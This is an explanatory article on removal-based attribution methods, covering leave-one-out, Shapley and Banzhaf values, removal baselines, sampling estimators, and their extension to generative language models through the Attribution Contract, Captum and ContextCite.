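# Leave-One-Out and Shapley Attribution for Generative Models

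## How removal-based explanations work for a classifier

Leave-one-out and Shapley attribution score how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. Both are removal-based explanations, in which an analyst removes part of the input, runs the model again and attributes the change in output to the missing part. John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in the nineteenth century as the method of difference, and psychologists who study how people assign blame call such comparisons subtractive counterfactuals. Machine learning researchers first applied the methods to classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few classes, and have since extended them to generative models, which write text.

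Consider a classifier that takes twelve facts about a person from a census, including age and education, and returns the probability that the person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person it returns 0.1, and an analyst wants to know which facts lowered this probability. With a linear model, the analyst could multiply each coefficient by the person's value for that fact, although Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this product implicitly compares the value with zero. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees perform too many operations to be interpreted this way. Removal can still be applied to them because it only requires running the model on altered inputs.

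### Three choices

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that three choices specify each of 26 published methods: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. A feature is whatever unit the analyst removes, such as a census answer, a pixel or a patch of an image. A coalition is the subset of features kept for one run of the model.

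Most models accept only complete inputs, so a feature can't simply be left out. The census classifier cannot run without all twelve facts, so removing one means putting something in its place. Covert and colleagues require that the result no longer depend on the removed value. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test because a mountain, for example, is still visible through the blur.

The behaviour to measure is usually the predicted probability of one class, or its log-odds. Some methods instead measure the model's loss, its error against the true label, so a feature that pushes the model towards a wrong answer gets a negative score. Others average the loss over a whole dataset, so their scores describe the model in general rather than a single prediction. The removal method and the chosen behaviour together define a value function v(S), which assigns one number to each coalition S.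 Twelve features have 4,096 coalitions, which is too many values to read individually, so they need to be summarised.

Four well-known methods fit into this scheme as follows, with LIME appearing twice because its treatment of images differs from its treatment of tables.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | Prediction | Leave-one-out |
| Permutation test | Draw from other rows of the dataset | Loss over the dataset | Leave-one-out |
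| LIME (images) | Set to a default, such as grey | Prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| LIME (tables) | Draw a value different from the original | Prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| SHAP | Average over plausible values | Prediction | Shapley value |

Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time and records how far the class probability falls. A permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset and records how much worse the model does. LIME makes many copies of an input with random sets of features missing, runs the model on all of them and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines v(S) as the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known and computes Shapley values from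 it.

The choices are independent, so an analyst can combine any removal with any behaviour and any summary. Covert and colleagues tried 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

### Three formulas and what they promise

Write N for the full set of n features. The leave-one-out score of feature i compares two runs, with everything present and with only i missing:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order. Each arrival changes the value of the coalition already present, and this change is the feature's marginal contribution. The Shapley value is its average over all orders of arrival:

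φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i. As Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, the factorials count the orders in which features can be added. The members of S can be added before i in |S|! orders, the remaining features can be added after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all.

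The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of power in voting bodies, drops the orders and gives every coalition the same weight:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

With three features, four coalitions leave out feature i: the empty one, two singletons and one pair. The Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each singleton and 1/3 for the pair, while the Banzhaf weights are all 1/4. In general, the Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on coalitions with about half the features when n is large, because most coalitions are about that size. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the coalition that contains every feature except i.

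Game theorists justify the Shapley value by the axioms it satisfies. Efficiency means that the scores of all features add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in value between the full input and the empty one, so a reader can treat them as shares of a total. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same score. The null-player axiom, which many papers call "dummy", gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity means that the scores for the sum of two games equal the sums of the scores for each game. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

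Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value satisfy symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. The Banzhaf value has a substitute for efficiency: if the analyst merges two features, the merged feature's score equals the sum of the two original scores. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value as the most complete summary, but acknowledge that whether efficiency or this substitute is better may depend on the use.

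### Two small games

Suppose a spam filter returns 1 when it flags an email and 0 otherwise, and an email contains two suspicious phrases, A and B. One version of the filter flags the email if it contains either phrase, while another flags it only if it contains both.

| Phrases present | v when either suffices | v when both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
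| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With the filter that needs only one of the two phrases, deleting A leaves B in place and the email stays flagged. A's leave-one-out score is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and B's is 0 by the same reasoning, even though the two phrases are the only reason for the flag. The Shapley value averages each phrase's contribution over the two orders in which the phrases can be added. Whichever phrase is added first raises the value from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each phrase contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is one half.

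The filter that needs both phrases stops flagging the email if either one is deleted, so each phrase's leave-one-out score is 1 − 0 = 1. The scores sum to 2, twice the value being divided. In the Shapley calculation, the first phrase added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders again gives each phrase one half.

The Shapley scores are identical in the two games, even though somebody who wants to get the email through must delete two phrases in one game and only one in the other. The leave-one-out scores are both 0 in the first case and both 1 in the second, which correctly reflects the effect of deleting one specific phrase. Leave-one-out does miss redundant causes, and textbooks often give this as the reason to prefer Shapley values, but here it detects a difference that the Shapley scores don't show.

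With two features, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal, since both weight the two possible coalitions equally. With three features, they can differ. If any one of three phrases is enough to produce the full effect, a phrase adds 1 to the empty coalition and nothing to the others. Each phrase then has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the three values sum to 1. Each phrase has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and these sum to 3/4, which leaves a quarter of the effect unattributed.

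Redundancy is common in real inputs. Covert and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and scored the pixels of 100 images using several methods. To test the scores, they removed pixels starting with the highest-ranked and measured the model's average loss as they went; a good ranking should make the loss rise quickly. With a removal method that accounted for correlations between pixels, the leave-one-out ranking produced an average loss of 0.43 and the Shapley ranking 3.15. A single pixel is nearly always predictable from the pixels around it, so removing it alone changes almost nothing and the leave-one-out scores are mostly noise. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the test somewhat favours the Shapley value, because both use sets of pixels of every size, but the gap is still large.

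### What takes the place of a removed feature

The value v(S) has been taken as given so far. To compute it, the analyst has to choose a removal baseline, which is whatever stands in for a missing feature, because they can't simply delete a census answer. The choice of baseline changes the scores as much as the formula does.

The simplest baseline is a fixed default value, such as zero or the feature's average. It takes one run per coalition and involves no estimation, but the default value carries meaning. Chen and colleagues give an example with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, a default of zero and a man as the person to explain. If the programmer coded men as 0, gender receives a score of 0. If the programmer coded men as 1 and adjusted the model to keep its predictions the same, gender receives −10. On the handwritten digits, black pixels have the value zero, so replacing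 them with zero changes nothing and they never receive credit, even though the empty space at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9.

Averaging over many replacement values avoids the dependence on a single default. The marginal approach draws the missing features from rows of the dataset, without regard to the features that stay, and averages the model's predictions. Some of the resulting inputs are absurd. A census record may end up combining the age of a teenager with the education of a surgeon, and the model has never seen anything like it. The conditional approach draws only values that go with the retained features, so that a teenager keeps a teenager's education. In symbols, with x for the input and f for the model, the two value functions are:

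marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from p(X_rest)

conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from p(X_rest | x_S)

Conditional distributions are hard to obtain. In an example from Chen and colleagues, conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet requires finding people in the data with exactly that height, and there may be none apart from the person under study. Practical methods therefore approximate them. One option is to train a surrogate model to reproduce the original model's predictions while random features are hidden from the surrogate.

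*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a two-feature example to show how much the choice matters. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
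| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the row where x₂ alone is known. Under the conditional approach, knowing that x₂ is 1 implies that x₁ is also 1, so the expected prediction rises to 1. Under the marginal approach, x₁ still varies freely and the expectation stays at 1/2. With Shapley values computed as before, marginal removal gives x₁ the whole difference of 1/2 and x₂ nothing, while conditional removal gives each feature 1/4.

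The values in the conditional column are those of the spam filter for which either phrase suffices, halved and shifted up. Conditional removal makes the unused feature act as a redundant copy of the used one, so leave-one-out gives 0 to both features, even though x₁ alone determines the output. With marginal removal, leave-one-out gives x₁ its full 1/2.

Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional approach from the laws of probability. A classifier estimates how likely each class is given all the features, and they propose to read v(S) as an estimate of how likely the class is given only the features in S. Bayes' rule and the additivity of probabilities constrain how the estimates from partial information relate to those from full information. For a given model and data distribution, averaging the model's output over the conditional distribution of the missing features is the only way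 of removing features that satisfies these constraints. A fixed default also corresponds to a valid set of probabilities, but only for an imaginary world in which every missing feature always takes its default value. With conditional removal and a model that predicts as well as possible, the value functions also become standard quantities of information theory. For example, when v(S) is minus the model's loss on the true label, it measures how much information the features in S carry about that label.

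The argument is sound, but it depends on the premise that v(S) is meant to estimate the outcome from partial knowledge. Under that premise, conditional removal is the only consistent choice. Janzing and colleagues start from a different premise. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what happens when somebody sets an input by hand. Setting x₂ by hand doesn't change x₁, so the other inputs should keep their ordinary distribution, which is the marginal approach. On this view, a score above zero for a feature the model never reads is wrong. Covert and colleagues don't go that far, but they agree that conditional removal can make unused features look important and that users who care about the model's mechanism may prefer another method.

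An unused feature can receive credit even though the Shapley value satisfies the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function v rather than to the model. In the conditional column above, x₂ adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so it is not a null player in that game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes from cases like this that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless as a reason to trust any particular Shapley value, since each way of defining v produces its own "unique" one. In the paper's model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no influence on the prediction, but conditional removal still gave them credit.

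In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) proposed choosing between marginal and conditional removal according to the purpose of the explanation, and tested the idea twice. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants try to lower their predicted risk by moving up to ten of their highest-scoring features to the average. Rankings from marginal removal lowered the risk much faster, as one would expect, because changing a feature that the model does not use cannot help an applicant. For the second test, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of them, and checked which ranking recovered more of the 40. Conditional removal recovered more, because the model had picked some genes from groups of correlated ones and dropped the rest, and conditional removal gave credit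 to the dropped ones too.

In an example from the same paper, a linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index an attribution of zero. Conditional removal gave it a nonzero attribution because it correlates with features the model uses. That result would mislead a programmer looking for a bug, but it might help an auditor who worries that the model has reconstructed a forbidden attribute from permitted ones. Chen and colleagues think most explanations are meant to describe the model itself, which favors marginal removal as the usual choice.

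Tests of explanation quality do not settle the dispute, because they also remove features. Covert and colleagues compared two sets of Shapley scores on the digits, one computed by replacing removed pixels with zero and the other by using a surrogate model. The zero-based scores did better when the test also replaced pixels with zero (10.29 to 4.44), but worse when the test used the surrogate (0.47 to 3.15). A good result may mean little more than that the test and the method remove features in the same way.

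Practice remains divided between conditional and marginal expectations. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional expectations, then approximated them with marginal ones for convenience. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular shap package still mainly estimates marginal values. *shapr* (2025), which presents a rival package, argues that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats the choice as controversial. The same choice arises in other forms for prompts, where a missing sentence has no average value and no column to shuffle.

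### Paying for the average

Leave-one-out runs the model n + 1 times, once with every feature present and once with each feature removed. Computing the exact Shapley value requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ coalitions, since each feature can be either in or out. That means 1,024 evaluations for ten features, 1,048,576 for twenty, and more than a billion for thirty. There is probably no general shortcut, because computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard.

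Permutation sampling gets around this by averaging over some orders of arrival instead of all of them. The procedure is short:

1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
2. Evaluate v with no features present.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, evaluating v after each addition.
4. Credit each feature with the change at the moment it arrived.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

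One pass takes n + 1 evaluations and yields a marginal contribution for every feature, because the value after adding one feature is the starting point for the next. With twenty features, 100 passes take 2,100 evaluations, while the exact answer takes more than a million. The credits within a pass always sum to v(N) − v(∅) because the intermediate values cancel, so the estimate satisfies efficiency however few orders the analyst samples.

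The estimate is unbiased, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of passes. In the spam filter for which either phrase suffices, phrase A receives 1 in each pass where it comes first and 0 otherwise. Its estimated score is the share of passes in which it came first, which varies like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. The estimate typically misses the true value of one half by about 0.05 after 100 passes and by about half that after 400.

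Better sampling can improve the estimates. One simple method is to run each order together with its reverse. For the spam filter, a single such pair gives the exact answer. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead adapts LIME. It evaluates a random selection of coalitions and fits a linear model to the results, but replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with weights that make the coefficients converge to the Shapley values. Covert and colleagues showed that weighting all coalitions equally would produce the Banzhaf values instead, so these summaries are all linear fits to the same game that differ in how heavily they weight each coalition.

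The best estimator depends on the number of features. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Kernel SHAP that paired every coalition with its complement was the most accurate for a given budget on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features with the most variable contributions were more accurate, probably because many features hardly mattered and needed few samples.

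### From a class to a text

Each of these calculations assumes that one run of the model on a coalition returns v(S), or at least a value that can be averaged with others to obtain it. A classifier meets this assumption because it outputs a short list of class probabilities, and the same input always produces the same list.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Up to this point the model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. A decoding program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end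 or the text reaches a length limit. The process is called autoregressive generation because each new token depends on the prompt and all the tokens generated before it.

The probability of a complete answer y with k tokens, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks a model for a two-word verdict on a film. The first token is "Good" with probability 0.6 and "Weak" with probability 0.4. After "Good", the next token is "acting" with probability 0.5. After "Weak", it is "acting" with probability 0.1 and "plot" with probability 0.8. So "Good acting" has probability 0.30, "Weak plot" 0.32 and "Weak acting" 0.04. The most probable of these three answers, "Weak plot", begins with the less probable first word. Two people who send the same prompt may well receive opposite verdicts, and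 both are equally the model's output, because the prompt fixes the whole set of probabilities rather than a single answer.

An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, the output would start with "Good" every time, and a reader would never see that "Weak" was almost as probable. Greedy decoding also makes the text brittle, because a slight change in the prompt can reverse a near tie at one token and change all the text that follows.

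We can list every output probability for a classifier with ten classes, but not for a generative model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Removing a sentence from the prompt shifts probability among all of these texts, so the analyst has to choose a single number to summarize the shift before computing a leave-one-out or Shapley score.

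## Which question a score answers: the Attribution Contract

Before choosing that number, the analyst has to decide which part of the output to explain and which parts of the input can receive credit. A classifier makes one prediction from one list of features, so neither decision needs much thought. But in autoregressive generation, each word is an output at one step and an input at every later step.

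*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores for these models have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things. Together these form an Attribution Contract, and their initials spell SCOPE.

| Element | What it specifies | In the census example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The quantity to explain, such as a probability or its logarithm | Probability of earning over $50,000 |
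| Conditioning | What stays in the input at its actual value and is never removed | Nothing |
| Output | The target, such as one token or a whole answer | The class "over $50,000" |
| Process | How the model produces its output | One run of the network |
| Eligible features | The parts that can receive a score | The twelve facts |

The eligible features are the players in the game, and the other four elements of the contract determine what v(S) measures. The removal baseline and the choice between leave-one-out and Shapley are part of the method, not the contract, so two analysts can agree on a contract and still get different scores.

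### One translation, three settings

In Nguyen's main example, a model receives the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and writes "Le chien est noir." An analyst could explain this output in at least three ways.

The next-token setting explains the word "noir" and gives credit to both the prompt and the words the model had already written, "Le chien est". The prompt-conditioned setting also explains "noir", but holds "Le chien est" fixed and gives credit only to the prompt. The whole-span setting explains all four French words together and also gives credit only to the prompt.

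Some invented numbers show how the settings differ under leave-one-out. Suppose that each French word has a probability of 0.9 given the full prompt and the French words before it. Deleting "dog" lowers the probability of "chien" to 0.01 and changes nothing else. Deleting "black" lowers "noir" to 0.05. Deleting the generated word "est" lowers "noir" to 0.1, since "le chien noir" is also good French. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

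| Word removed | Next-token | Prompt-conditioned | Whole span |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |
| "black" | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| "est" (generated) | 2.20 | not eligible | not eligible |

"Dog" has no effect on "noir" but is the most important word for the whole sentence. Each whole-span score is the sum of the prompt-conditioned scores for each French word, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and both leave-one-out and Shapley values satisfy additivity.

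### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and the summary contains a name that isn't in the document. An engineer runs an attribution method on the name, with the document and the summary up to that point as input. The method assigns most of the credit to the words just before the name and little to the document. The engineer concludes that the document played no part and starts adjusting how the model decodes text.

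The scores don't support that conclusion because they come from the next-token setting, where the preceding words rightly get credit for helping to predict what follows. To find which passage of the document contributed to the invented name, the engineer would have to hold the unfinished summary fixed and score only the document. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating credit given to a model's own words as an answer to a question about the prompt. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses "self-attribution" in a different sense, for a model's own statement of what information it relied on.

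Nguyen measured how credit was divided when OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model from 2024, answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each. In the next-token setting, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total credit, measured by the absolute values of the scores. The question received 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, mainly the one that marks the beginning of the text, which tends to receive credit even though it carries no content.

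Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and scored the prompt again. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the old one, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the two top-five lists overlapped by 56%. Hiding the generated tokens' scores in the first setting therefore doesn't give the results of the second.

### From gradients to removal

All of these measurements use Integrated Gradients. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients starts with every eligible embedding at zero, gradually moves them all to their real values, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. It doesn't remove anything, and only some of Nguyen's findings also hold for removal-based scores.

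The ranking does not change under leave-one-out. In the translation table, "black" scores 2.89 whether or not the generated words are eligible, because leave-one-out always removes it with everything else in place. Shapley values do change, because they include coalitions without the generated words. For example, if "Le chien est" is a single feature, "noir" might have probability 0.05 when "black" is present without it and 0 when both are missing. Measured in probability, "black" would then have a Shapley value of (0.05 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.45 if the generated words are eligible and 0.85 if they are fixed. With more words in the prompt, the ranking of those words can change too.

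Nguyen also compared three scores for the same token: its probability, the logarithm of that probability, and its logit, which is the raw score before softmax. The rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 between probability and log-probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.62 between logit and probability. Leave-one-out gives the same ranking for probability and log-probability, because every removal is compared with the same starting value and taking logarithms preserves the order of the probabilities after removal. The logit can still produce a different ranking, because a token's probability may fall while its logit stays the same if the logits of other tokens rise.

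Shapley values are sensitive to the logarithm as well. Take three words, A, B and C, and suppose the answer has these probabilities:

| Words present | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| B only | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| B and C | 0.6 | −0.51 |

With three features, A has a higher Shapley value than B exactly when its average over its two rows is higher. B has the higher average probability (0.30 to 0.26), but A has the higher average log-probability (−2.65 to −3.71). B's advantage in the coalition where the answer is already likely counts for more on the probability scale, while A makes a very unlikely answer ten times more likely, which counts for more on the log scale.

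Nguyen's result on completeness is specific to gradients. Completeness, the counterpart of efficiency, means that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. As the embeddings move from zero to their real values, the router switches abruptly between subnetworks, and gradients don't capture these jumps. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the router's choices fixed, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Shapley values don't have this problem because they use only the outputs of complete runs and satisfy efficiency regardless of routing.

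Attribution scores can rank tokens well even when they fail completeness. Nguyen removed tokens in order of their attribution scores and checked whether the target's score fell faster than under random orders. It did for 91% of targets, and a similar test that added tokens back succeeded for 78%. Success was only weakly related to the size of the completeness gap, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. Scores that add up can also mislead, as when a Shapley estimate from a single random order credits only one of the spam filter's two interchangeable phrases.

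### Influence that passes through generated text

Holding the generated text fixed avoids the fallacy, but the score then measures only a sentence's direct influence on the output, not its influence through earlier generated words. In the summary example, a sentence in the document may have led the model to write "according to the hospital's director", and those words may have led it to invent a name. If the analyst keeps those words in place, deleting the sentence barely changes the probability of the name.

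*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) measured how much this matters for removal. Four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models reasoned in writing through maths word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and the attribution methods explained the final sentence of each response. The basic method replaced one sentence at a time with end-of-text tokens and recorded the drop in log-probability. An extension, CAGE, also scores how much each generated sentence depends on earlier ones and multiplies these dependencies along every path back to the prompt. If the answer depends on a reasoning step with weight 0.8 and the step depends on a prompt sentence with weight 0.5, that path adds 0.4 to the prompt sentence's score.

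They then measured the share of relevant prompt sentences whose credit was between half and one and a half times an even split. Including the paths raised this share from between 0.19 and 0.26, depending on the model, to between 0.42 and 0.44. This measure favours methods that spread credit evenly, but the paths also improved every ranking in separate deletion tests on the same problems. However, CAGE relies on strong assumptions. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one and treats influence as if it multiplied along a chain.

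Sometimes the analyst wants to score the generated text itself. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines two tasks that differ mainly in their eligible features. Context attribution scores the sentences of a supplied document, and thought attribution scores the sentences of the reasoning that a model wrote before its answer. In thought attribution, high scores for generated sentences are intended and do not indicate a fallacy.

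### Rescoring and regenerating

After removing a feature, an analyst can measure the effect on the output in two ways. Rescoring keeps the original output y\* and computes its probability under the altered input. Regenerating has the model write a new output and compares it with the original. Writing x_S for the input with only coalition S present, the value functions are:

rescoring: v(S) = log P(y\* | x_S)

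regenerating: v(S) = average similarity between Y and y\*, with Y drawn from P(· | x_S)

ContextCite, for example, rescores the original answer, while TokenSHAP regenerates.

The two can disagree in either direction. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and adds "Answer in one word." The model writes "Paris" with probability 0.8 and "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.1. Without the instruction, these probabilities become 0.2 and 0.7. Rescoring "Paris" gives the instruction a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. An analyst who regenerates the answer and compares only the city named gives the instruction a score of zero, because removing it changes the wording but the model still names Paris nine times in ten.

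Suppose that deleting a sentence from a supporting document lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.6. Rescoring gives a drop of 0.41 in natural log-probability. With greedy decoding, the regenerated answer is still "Paris", so the sentence scores zero even though it made the answer much more likely. Sampling many answers would reveal the change but take more compute.

Experiments also suggest that the choice matters. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) found that, for older summarisation and question-answering models, rankings from rescoring clearly differed from rankings based on the similarity of regenerated text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four attribution methods on newer models, including Qwen3-32B. One method was best at predicting the original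 answer's probability in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When the test was whether the model still answered correctly, another method did best in seven of nine settings. The two tests used different datasets, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

According to Nguyen, a fair test of attribution scores removes only the eligible features, keeps the conditioning fixed and measures the score named in the contract. Testing a rescoring method by regenerating the text would answer a different question. In practice, the choice between rescoring and regenerating often depends on access to the model. Rescoring requires the model's probabilities for a given text, and *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* lists GPT-5 and Claude among the closed models that don't return any.

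### Targets in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. A common type starts with every position of the answer masked and fills positions in over many steps, in no fixed order, so there is no "next token" to explain. Nguyen describes three alternatives, using a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris":

- State-level attribution explains a partly filled answer, with the prompt and earlier states eligible.
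- Denoising-stage attribution treats the steps themselves as features. The analyst disturbs one step and measures the change in the probability of "Paris".
- Prompt-to-output attribution explains the finished answer by the words of the prompt, much like the whole-span setting.

In the third case, rescoring an answer means running the entire chain of steps again for each altered prompt.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) describes its gradient method as the first concrete method for such contracts. The method scores the prompt at each step while holding the tokens generated so far fixed. By default, the target is whatever the model has filled in by that step, so scores from an early and a late step may explain different texts. Using the same target at every step makes the scores comparable. Removal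 is also easier to define for diffusion language models because the mask token stands for missing text throughout their training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that autoregressive models have no such trained baseline.

### What Captum explains by default

Software defaults settle many of these choices before the analyst does. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced tools for generated text in Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, if the user gives no target, the model generates one by continuing the prompt with greedy decoding for up to 25 new tokens. Captum's removal-based tool then uses this same text for every altered prompt. Its source code appends the target tokens one by one and sums their log-probabilities. The default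 is therefore rescoring in the whole-span setting. With leave-one-out and Shapley values, the tool also returns a separate score for each target token, which corresponds to the prompt-conditioned setting.

Nguyen instead places Captum in the next-token setting and counts generated tokens among the eligible features. That doesn't match Captum's code, which reports scores only for parts of the prompt. Even the gradient version discards the scores of earlier output tokens.

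Separate scores can show large effects that their sum hides. Miglani and colleagues explained the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" for a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. "Palm Coast" had a Shapley value of 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so a reader who saw only the total would think the city hardly mattered.

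Users can also supply a target that the model didn't write. Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* uses the same prompt, and the model lists Dave's interests as "travel, golf, and hiking", but the tutorial computes attribution scores for the golf, hiking and cooking version. Those scores show what makes that sentence more or less likely, whether or not the model would ever produce it.

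## Rescoring a fixed answer: ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model per feature, so scoring each sentence of a long document takes many runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores every sentence of a supplied text from as few as 32 runs. It deletes random halves of the text, rescores the original answer each time and fits a linear model to the results. In the terms of the Attribution Contract, only the supplied text can receive credit, while the user's query and any earlier part of the answer stay fixed.

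### From deleted sentences to scores

The analyst starts with a context, a query and the answer that the model gave, and proceeds as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Toss a fair coin for each sentence and delete it on tails.
3. Give the model the remaining text with the same query, and compute the probability p of the original answer.
4. Convert p to log-odds with the logit transform, ln(p / (1 − p)).
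5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new coin tosses.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sentences present.
7. Read each sentence's weight as its score.

Write g(S) for the log-odds of the answer when only the sentences in S are present. With n random subsets S₁ to Sₙ, the fit chooses an intercept b and weights w that minimise:

(1/2n) Σⱼ [ g(Sⱼ) − b − Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} w(i) ]² + λ Σᵢ |w(i)|

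The first part is the usual squared error. The second penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Statisticians call this combination LASSO.

ContextCite uses the logit transform because a linear model can predict any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For a long answer, p is tiny, so the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. The two differ when the answer is almost certain. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the log-probability.

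In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B describes the weather in Antarctica in January from an article of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model on 32 random subsets of its sentences. A sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula received a weight of 58.1, and one about monthly means at McMurdo Station received 33.9. The next highest weight was 3.06, for a sentence about how dry the continent is, and the heading "Ice shelves" received −1.71. Deleting the top two sentences together lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

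The analyst can also explain a single statement within the answer by rescoring only that statement. This requires almost no extra computation, because each run already returns the probability of every token in the answer.

### Why 32 runs can be enough

The Antarctica example has 98 unknown weights and only 32 measurements. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit those measurements perfectly, and ordinary least squares provides no basis for choosing among them. The LASSO penalty favours a fit with few non-zero weights, which is a good guess if the answer depends on few sentences.

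To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted those that changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. For 95% of statements, the count was at most 11 in news summaries and at most 6 in answers to Natural Questions, where the context averages 103 sentences. These counts come from leave-one-out, so they miss sentences whose facts appear elsewhere in the context.

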